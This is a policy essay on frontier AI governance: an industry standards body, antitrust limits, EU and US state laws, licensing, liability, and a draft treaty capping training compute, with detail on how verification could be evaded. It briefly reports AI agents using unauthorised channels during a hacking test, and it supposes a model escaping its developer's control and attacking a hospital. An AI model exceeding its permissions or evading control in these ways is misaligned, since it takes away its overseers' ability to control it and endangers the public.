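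### A regulator that the developers would run

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a more ambitious plan on 14 July, in which an American-led organisation would check frontier models before developers released them. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. He based the idea on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

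OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. They decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

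金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the most detail on the Authority's tasks. The Authority would support third-party safety tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into specific standards, and set the qualifications that auditors need. Setting those qualifications could fix a weakness in the Accord, which lets each company decide for itself who is a competent auditor.

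The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does it now. A body that only wrote standards would be cheap and quick to set up. One that ran its own tests would know things developers hadn't disclosed, but it would need access to unreleased models and enough computing power to test them properly. The planners also haven't set out any enforcement powers, and the comparison with FINRA doesn't hold for enforcement.

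FINRA gets its power from Congress. Federal securities law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to close. FINRA can also fine brokers or ban them from the industry. The SEC approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, so even a private body backed by statute may not be able to put a firm out of business on its own.

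| | FINRA | White House Accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers, by law | Six companies, by choice | Three companies so far, by choice |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | Each company, with joint meetings on standards | The Authority |
| What a violator faces | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No penalty in the text | Undecided |
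| Government's role | Supervises FINRA and reviews its penalties | Signed the text and follows progress | None planned |

Without a statute, a developer could decline to join the Authority, or leave after a bad test result. Private standards can still work when someone powerful insists on them. Visa and Mastercard have no legal authority over shops, but a shop that ignores their security standard can lose the ability to take cards. Large customers or insurers could likewise refuse to deal with a developer that lacked the Authority's approval, or cloud companies could refuse to rent it chips. Such refusals would put real pressure on a developer that depends on selling its models, but less on a company that owned its data centres and kept its best system to itself.

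The government may become involved again. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. It is unclear whether this would be the Authority or a body that develops from the signatories' regular meetings under the Accord.

### Whom the Authority would protect

Meta and Nvidia oppose the Authority, arguing that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but his complaint, quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose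 interests the rules are protecting".

Rules can unintentionally exclude smaller developers, because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the size of the company. If testing a model cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on testing, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. The founders could also write their own practices into the standards, for example by requiring a type of monitoring that only they had built.

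Altman's case for the project is that people get very scared when they suspect that competition will make some companies cut corners, and that the industry should coordinate so that it has time to develop AI safely. That is a reason to have standards, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who writes them. Hassabis's original design offers a better reply. It would test only the most powerful systems, so a small company with models well below the frontier would have nothing to submit, and the big companies would pay most of the bill. The developers who still had to submit would be those whose models could do the most damage. Whether this reply holds depends on where the Authority sets the threshold and how often it moves it, which the three founders decide for now.

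The objectors have commercial interests too. Meta trains models that compete with those of the founders, and Nvidia makes more money when more companies buy chips and use them faster. But both signed the Accord, which also commits companies to meeting regularly to set standards, so they don't oppose joint standards in general. The difference is that all six signatories take part in those meetings, while three competitors control the planning of the Authority. The simplest concession would be to give outsiders seats on the Authority's governing board, and the founders would give up little by doing so if their goal is safety.

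### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Competition law is the main legal obstacle to these arrangements. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, American courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements between competitors, including most technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

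A shared method for testing models' hacking ability would probably be lawful under antitrust law, as long as the companies didn't use it to shut others out. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by six months would look much more like restricting output. Government lawyers can prosecute agreements to restrict output, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

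Good intentions may not be a legal defence. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and said, in effect, that anyone who thinks competition is dangerous should take the argument to Congress. Amodei's case for pacing is similar, since he argues that a commercial race increases AI's risks. Developers could try to distinguish their agreement by tying each delay to a specific safety test that any company could pass, which would restrict untested models rather than competition in general.

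A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate antitrust law, which may be why Amodei made embedded evaluators a unilateral commitment. Altman was free to match it, because a company may copy a competitor as long as the two haven't agreed to act together. But plaintiffs who allege an agreement look for evidence such as a public appeal followed by a public acceptance. According to Crowell & Moring, some plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development, and the firm thinks the Accord's regular meetings may raise similar concerns.

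Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Ferguson's FTC can sue over anticompetitive agreements, and his seat on the Force lets the companies ask him about a plan first. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. Neither agency can stop a private plaintiff from suing.

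Brokers have more protection because the SEC supervises FINRA. In 1963, when the New York Stock Exchange cut a dealer's wire connections to its members without explaining why, the Supreme Court found the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix commission rates, which the SEC could review. By that logic, a Standards Authority without government oversight would be most exposed to liability when it did what makes a regulator useful, such as telling a company it can't release a model.

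Congress could solve this by exempting the Authority from antitrust law and putting a public agency in charge of it. The Defense Production Act may offer a quicker route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that keep to the terms a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress wrote that provision to help industry produce more in an emergency, and using it to limit production would be new.

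## Laws in Europe and the American states

Developers can obey a law without their competitors' agreement or an antitrust exemption. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. The European law lets officials take a dangerous model off the market, but it may not cover a model that its developer keeps to itself. The American laws cover such a model but don't let officials stop it.

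### Who the laws cover and what they require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Any company that puts one on the European market must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail on these duties, and signing it helps a company show that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

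The American threshold is ten times higher than the European one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A run on 100,000 chips, performing 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would pass the European threshold in 28 hours and the American one in under twelve days.

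Most of SB 53's duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no revenue would be exempt from these duties, however capable its model.

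All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The definition is narrow enough that stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. It isn't clear that the break-in at Hugging Face would count, since it injured nobody and presumably did far less than a billion dollars of damage. It would have to involve a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents used unauthorised channels, but they did so during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either side.

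New York copied most of this in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe one has occurred. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

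The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows New York's law and adds an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

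California passed two laws about auditors in September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", but it explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). The register may therefore open a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

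| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Companies with general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | As SB 53, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53 | AI auditors |
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations; "large" means over $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Seeking state recognition, or auditing compliance with state law |
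| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure weights | Publish and follow a framework; report on internal use; report incidents in 15 days | As SB 53, but incidents in 72 hours; disclosure statement | As New York, plus a yearly audit | Show competence and independence; register |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | Loss of recognition or registration |
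| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Criteria by January 2028; register by January 2029 |
| Can it stop a dangerous model? | Yes, on the EU market | No | No | No | No |
| Does it reach a model used only internally? | Doubtful | Yes, through reports | Yes, through reports | Yes, through reports and audits | No |

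### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company. If these don't settle the matter, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model through the company's interface or with deeper access that may include source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

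A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million, or about ten minutes of its revenue, for a single violation of SB 53.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered any frontier model off the market, though it may have requested documents without announcing it. Its best-known dispute with a developer, over access to Claude Mythos Preview, took place before August, when it could still only ask for access. The new power to order a model's withdrawal would not have helped, because officials wanted access to a model that Anthropic was withholding from Europe. A developer that gives a model only to a few American customers may not have put it on the European market, in which case the Commission's right to test it would also be in doubt.

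A withdrawal order also leaves the model running outside Europe. The developer still has the weights, and its staff there can go on using them. But Europe is a large market, so the threat of an order would matter to any company that depends on sales, though much less to one that had stopped selling its best systems.

### Why the state laws can't stop a model

The state laws require a company to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises to halt development when a model reaches a certain threshold, breaking the promise is a violation, and the attorney general can ask a court for a fine. Outsiders could do less when safety frameworks were purely voluntary. However, a company can change a promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

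Legislators had considered going further. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes earlier proposals for a "kill switch" for some AI and third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the best-known of them, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in 2025, but the final RAISE Act omits it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum fines as $10 million and $30 million, and the final ones are 90% lower.

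New York prohibits developing a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, which makes the statement a little like a licence. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing in the law lets officials reject it because the model is dangerous. Illinois requires a similar statement. A version of its bill from before final passage set the fine for operating without one at $1,000 a day.

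The Illinois audit is the most demanding requirement in any of the state laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the people in charge of safety have real authority. Such an audit might have uncovered the complaints about poor monitoring that OpenAI employees reportedly made before July. But the company may require auditors to read everything on its premises and take no notes. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The voluntary audits under the White House Accord share this weakness. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts and leaves the public to judge them.

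### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company in San Francisco has $5 billion in revenue and research staff in New York and Chicago. In March 2028 it starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In June the company's tests show that the model can break into well-protected networks without human help. Managers decide not to release it, and on 1 July they start using it for the company's own AI research.

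New York and Illinois already have the company's disclosure statement, which need not mention the new model. None of the three states requires a report when a training run starts or when a test finds a dangerous capability. The company also doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it gives the model to a third party. Its framework must explain how it reviews the safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, but the company decides whether to go ahead with that use.

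The three states would probably learn of the danger at the end of September, when the next quarterly summary of internal risks is due. California lets the developer specify another "reasonable" schedule, while New York has to agree to any other schedule. The summary covers "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that hadn't assessed the risk would have nothing to send, though it might then be breaking its own framework. If the model sped up research tenfold, the company would make as much progress in those three months as it would in two and a half years at the ordinary pace, all before any official read about it.

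An employee could tell the authorities much sooner. The California and Illinois laws protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, so they could call the attorney general on 1 July. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, and most of the company's engineers in the other two states would not have that responsibility, so all of these employees would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. The Illinois auditor might also come across the model, but perhaps not until 2029.

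If the model escaped and attacked a hospital, killing people, the company would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. All three states also require the company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death.

Officials who read the September summary couldn't order the company to stop. They could look for a breach of the framework or tell someone with more power. New York's law expressly lets its office share these summaries with other government bodies. California's law mentions sharing incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries. The most likely recipient with real power over the company would be the federal government, whose Commerce Department could try to bar the company's foreign employees from using the model, as it did with Fable in June.

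It is harder to say whether the EU could act. The AI Act exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages at the front of the law) also says that the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers. But the same recital ends by saying that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could cite that sentence to claim authority over the model, and the company would reply that a recital can't override the Act's exemptions. If the model had helped build a product sold in Europe, the Commission could at least ask about it while investigating the product. Otherwise, the Commission might never learn that the model existed.

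The laws also define which risks a company must address. In all three states, a catastrophic risk means a chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A model's attack on a rival's network, ordered and supervised by the chief executive, is hard to fit under any of the three. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The laws were written mainly for accidents and misuse by outsiders, so they barely cover the company in Cotra's scenario or the president with an obedient army in Forethought's.

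### Licences for training runs

A licensing law would require AI developers to get permission before certain steps. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Some versions would require a license only to release a model. Stricter versions would require a developer to apply before a large training run and describe the run's size, its security and how staff would monitor the model. The agency could attach conditions, such as stopping at agreed points for tests, and refuse to allow the next stage if the results were bad. The law could also forbid cloud companies to rent out chips for unlicensed runs.

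The argument for requiring a licence before training is that this is the last moment when prevention is still possible. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them or use them in secret. A licence would also cover models that the developer never intends to sell, and officials would learn about the company's run months before the September summary. It would slow every developer in the country equally, which no company can do alone. Because the government would impose the delay, the companies wouldn't need an agreement that might violate antitrust law.

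Opponents fear that big companies would capture the agency. When Altman called for licences, OpenAI had the world's best-known model, and a costly application process would have made it harder for newcomers to catch up. The agency would also need to hire from the companies it regulates, or depend on them for technical advice. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, but officials would be under pressure to lower it as smaller training runs produced more powerful models.

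The agency would also have trouble judging an application. A drug company asking to start human trials can show regulators laboratory and animal results. A developer asking to train a model has no model to show yet, and according to OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody could predict from a training run's size which abilities would appear. Officials could still check security and monitoring in advance, which would have been useful at OpenAI in July. The British AI Security Institute shows that a government can employ people who understand these systems, although it advises companies and has no power to refuse them permission.

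Training compute is a poor measure of danger, and it is getting worse. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years and would no longer require a licence. A company can also distil a large model into a small one, or use far more computation each time it runs the model, as in Tillman's compute extrapolation. Lawmakers could add other triggers, such as a company's research spending or the share of its research that AI does. Outsiders would find these harder to check than the number of chips in a building, so compute remains the usual starting point, including in proposals for international limits.

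The events of June suggest another objection, that an agency with the power to refuse licences can refuse one to a company the president dislikes. The Commerce Department recalled Fable without showing Anthropic its evidence. A licensing system would be safer if an independent commission ran it, gave written reasons and had to defend them quickly in court. Without those protections, it would give a head of government a veto over every frontier developer. It would still improve on June in one respect, because companies would know the rules in advance.

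### Liability instead of permission

The main alternative is to let companies build what they like and make them pay for any harm their models cause. Officials don't have to predict what a model will do, and the company, which knows most about the model, has a reason to be careful. The cost of insurance could also show how dangerous outsiders think a model is.

Liability works for ordinary accidents but badly for the largest ones. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They would be tempted to release the model even if its expected damage far exceeded its benefits. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have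 been much worse. Companies would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk in advance, but juries would have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe that didn't happen.

Lawsuits also require a victim, so in the example nobody could sue the company in July, because the model hadn't harmed anyone. A group that expected to control the courts after seizing power would have no reason to fear them.

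Neither New York's law nor Illinois' gives private citizens a right to sue over violations. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims, but the signed text only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its revised law on defective products covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, people who suffer injuries or property damage won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

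### Washington against the states

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, all of these state laws. Developers dislike following several sets of rules, and the Trump administration argues that state laws slow the industry down. A 2025 budget bill would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. California enacted SB 53 after that vote, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes.

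The White House then issued an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some of their federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. The threat hasn't stopped legislators. New York finalised the RAISE Act after the order, and Illinois and California passed their auditing laws months later.

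All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises it. Illinois would also expect that standard to include independent audits. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer substitute a commitment to the EU's code, or an agreement with a federal agency, for the state's own safety protocol.

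So far there is no such federal standard, and Trump's June order on frontier models ruled out mandatory licensing. His September order on the term "Super Intelligence" changes little for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), but it told his science adviser to draft a new legal definition by late November. If Congress later used that definition to specify which state laws a federal statute displaces, a broad one would displace more of them.

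Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a government evaluation programme before deployment. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a stricter bill from September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Unlike the state laws, it would apply to the company in the example before it had trained anything, provided that officials could tell which training runs counted as "advanced".

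After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass a pause, a ban and a national moratorium on data centres. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A majority can hold hearings and demand documents from developers, which could reveal more about internal models than the state reports do. But Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats are far short of that on their own, and not all of them support a ban.

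The most plausible federal law before 2029 would make audits like the Accord's compulsory and, in exchange, bar states from regulating frontier developers. Whether it would be stricter than today's rules depends on details such as who chooses the auditor and whether developers must still report on internal use. Another accident like the one in July could quickly change the votes in Congress. Until Congress acts, the only binding American rules written for frontier developers are state laws, which allow a company to train and use a dangerous model as long as it files its reports on time.

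## A treaty to ban superintelligence until it is safe

A stricter American law would not stop developers in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, to stop anyone from building it.

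*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training compute, along with an emergency hotline and a review conference at least once a year. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the newer draft as only one example of such an agreement and its numbers as guesses.

The case for the treaty holds even if MIRI is too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would never accept even a 10% chance of extinction from nuclear power. The group wants development to stop well before any training run produces a dangerous system, because nobody can predict which one will. A ban would also keep any company or president from commanding a superintelligent workforce, as in Cotra's and Forethought's scenarios.

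People who reject the treaty mostly disagree with its supporters about how hard alignment is. If early AI systems could do the research needed to make their successors safe, a short pause would be enough, and a halt of several decades would give up enormous benefits for little gain. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy.

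### Two governments with a veto each

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later and would act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep a register of chips, approve medium-sized training runs and coordinate inspections. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could sign the treaty and suggest amendments but would have no vote on the council.

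Neither power would be likely to sign without a veto, but short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the council's consent, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each side's intelligence agencies to make up for blocked inspections, and they let any member act against a violation without waiting for the council.

### The training cap

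The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, which only impose duties. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using them, but nobody could add more than 10²³ operations of training to any model older than the treaty.

Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. The developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

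To enforce the ban, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The owners would keep the chips and could go on running existing models on them.

A cluster of exactly 16 chips would escape registration. At low precision, one H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the paper assumes that a well-run cluster achieves half of that. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would reach the level that needs permission in 7.3 days, and the limit on further training of an older model in 73 days. Someone with half a million dollars could substantially retrain a strong open-weight model in under three months.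 The run would be illegal after the first week, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to the cap of 10²⁴ | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

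For most cluster sizes, the proposed timetable gives inspectors about as long to find a cluster as the cluster needs to reach the cap. The largest sites could pass the cap within hours, so inspectors would have to be there when the treaty took effect. The treaty text also requires governments to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but the timetable allows up to two years for the smallest.

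An evader could also split a training run among many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips could together reach the cap in a week if exchanging data did not slow them down, though in practice it would slow them a lot. The treaty counts chips that train together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector would first have to detect that the sites were training together.

### Better algorithms and the ban on research

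Better training methods weaken any fixed cap on training compute, because developers can get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues rely on Epoch AI's estimate that this efficiency triples each year. The 2024 study behind that estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. OpenAI researchers had estimated about 1.7 in 2020, and Dario Amodei guessed about four in early 2025.

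After three years of threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, the unregistered cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in 27 days instead of two years. Across the range of estimates, it would take between five days and five months. Progress also comes in jumps. By itself, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

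Officials could keep lowering the cap, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also banning research that makes training cheaper. The ban would cover better general training methods, ways to train across scattered machines, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

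The treaty would severely restrict free inquiry. Signatories would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Inspectors could interview researchers and track their employment, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations that seem risky. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

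They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is justified here because it would affect few people. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it. The Supreme Court never decided whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. They also cite American export controls, which treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996 but did not stop the methods from spreading.

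Restricting 5,000 people might be feasible, but tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Machine learning also doesn't require a restricted material like uranium. A ban would probably slow progress a great deal, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, but it couldn't stop progress completely.

AI systems can now do some of this research as well. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, existing models didn't seem capable enough to advance the field much, so the draft concentrated on training and left the use of existing models fairly free. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people ran it. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. Inspectors would now have to tell a data centre full of models answering customers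 from one full of models designing better training methods. Scher and colleagues say such monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible.

### What each layer of verification would miss

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Some rely on features built into chips, some on devices attached to chips, and others on people. The researchers found that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

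Chip production records are the best starting point for tracking chips, because few companies can make the parts. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and sales records would show where most older ones went. But the records would not show where smuggled chips ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. China's factories would also have to show inspectors their records, and Taiwan, which China claims, would need a special arrangement like the one that lets nuclear inspectors into its reactors.

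Satellites and power meters can find large sites that the records missed. An H100 uses about 700 watts, a little over half the average draw of an American home, so 10,000 of them use as much electricity as a small town and give off a matching amount of heat. A thousand smuggled chips are much harder to spot, and could still reach the cap in 12 days. Sixteen H100s use only about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. A state could also disguise a large site as an aluminium smelter, so the proposal includes inspecting smelters.

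An inspector who entered a data centre would recognise it as one, but could not see what the chips were computing. To check, the Coalition Technical Body could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. It could also restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, though new training methods might remove that difference. Inspectors could make at most 20 short-notice visits to a country each year, and the treaty would treat military data centres more leniently.

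Chips that report their location or refuse forbidden work could replace most of these visits. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier estimates, think it would take two to five years to develop devices that can resist a government trying to defeat them secretly. Owners of today's chips could decline to install tracking software.

Interviews and whistleblowers are the only good ways to catch research that uses few chips. The draft treaty promises informants asylum for themselves and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. But an engineer in a secret military programme would take an enormous risk by reporting it, and might not know that the work was illegal. As AI agents replace researchers, fewer people would have anything to report.

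Together, these layers would make it very difficult to hide a site with tens of thousands of chips, but they would be much less effective against a dozen people with a few hundred chips and a new idea. The treaty's chance of success therefore depends on how much such a group could do, which nobody knows.

### Outsiders and countries that leave

Countries that stayed out of the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any of them could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The acting country would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which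 destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it gave up or destroyed its registered chips and chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence wouldn't do either. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the consequences.

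The greater worry is how quickly a country could break out of the treaty. The chips would still exist, so it could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. A frontier-sized run that takes 100,000 chips 90 days would in principle take a million chips nine days. The treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which would use up most of that time. Members could skip these steps in an emergency, but they would have to decide within a week whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country.

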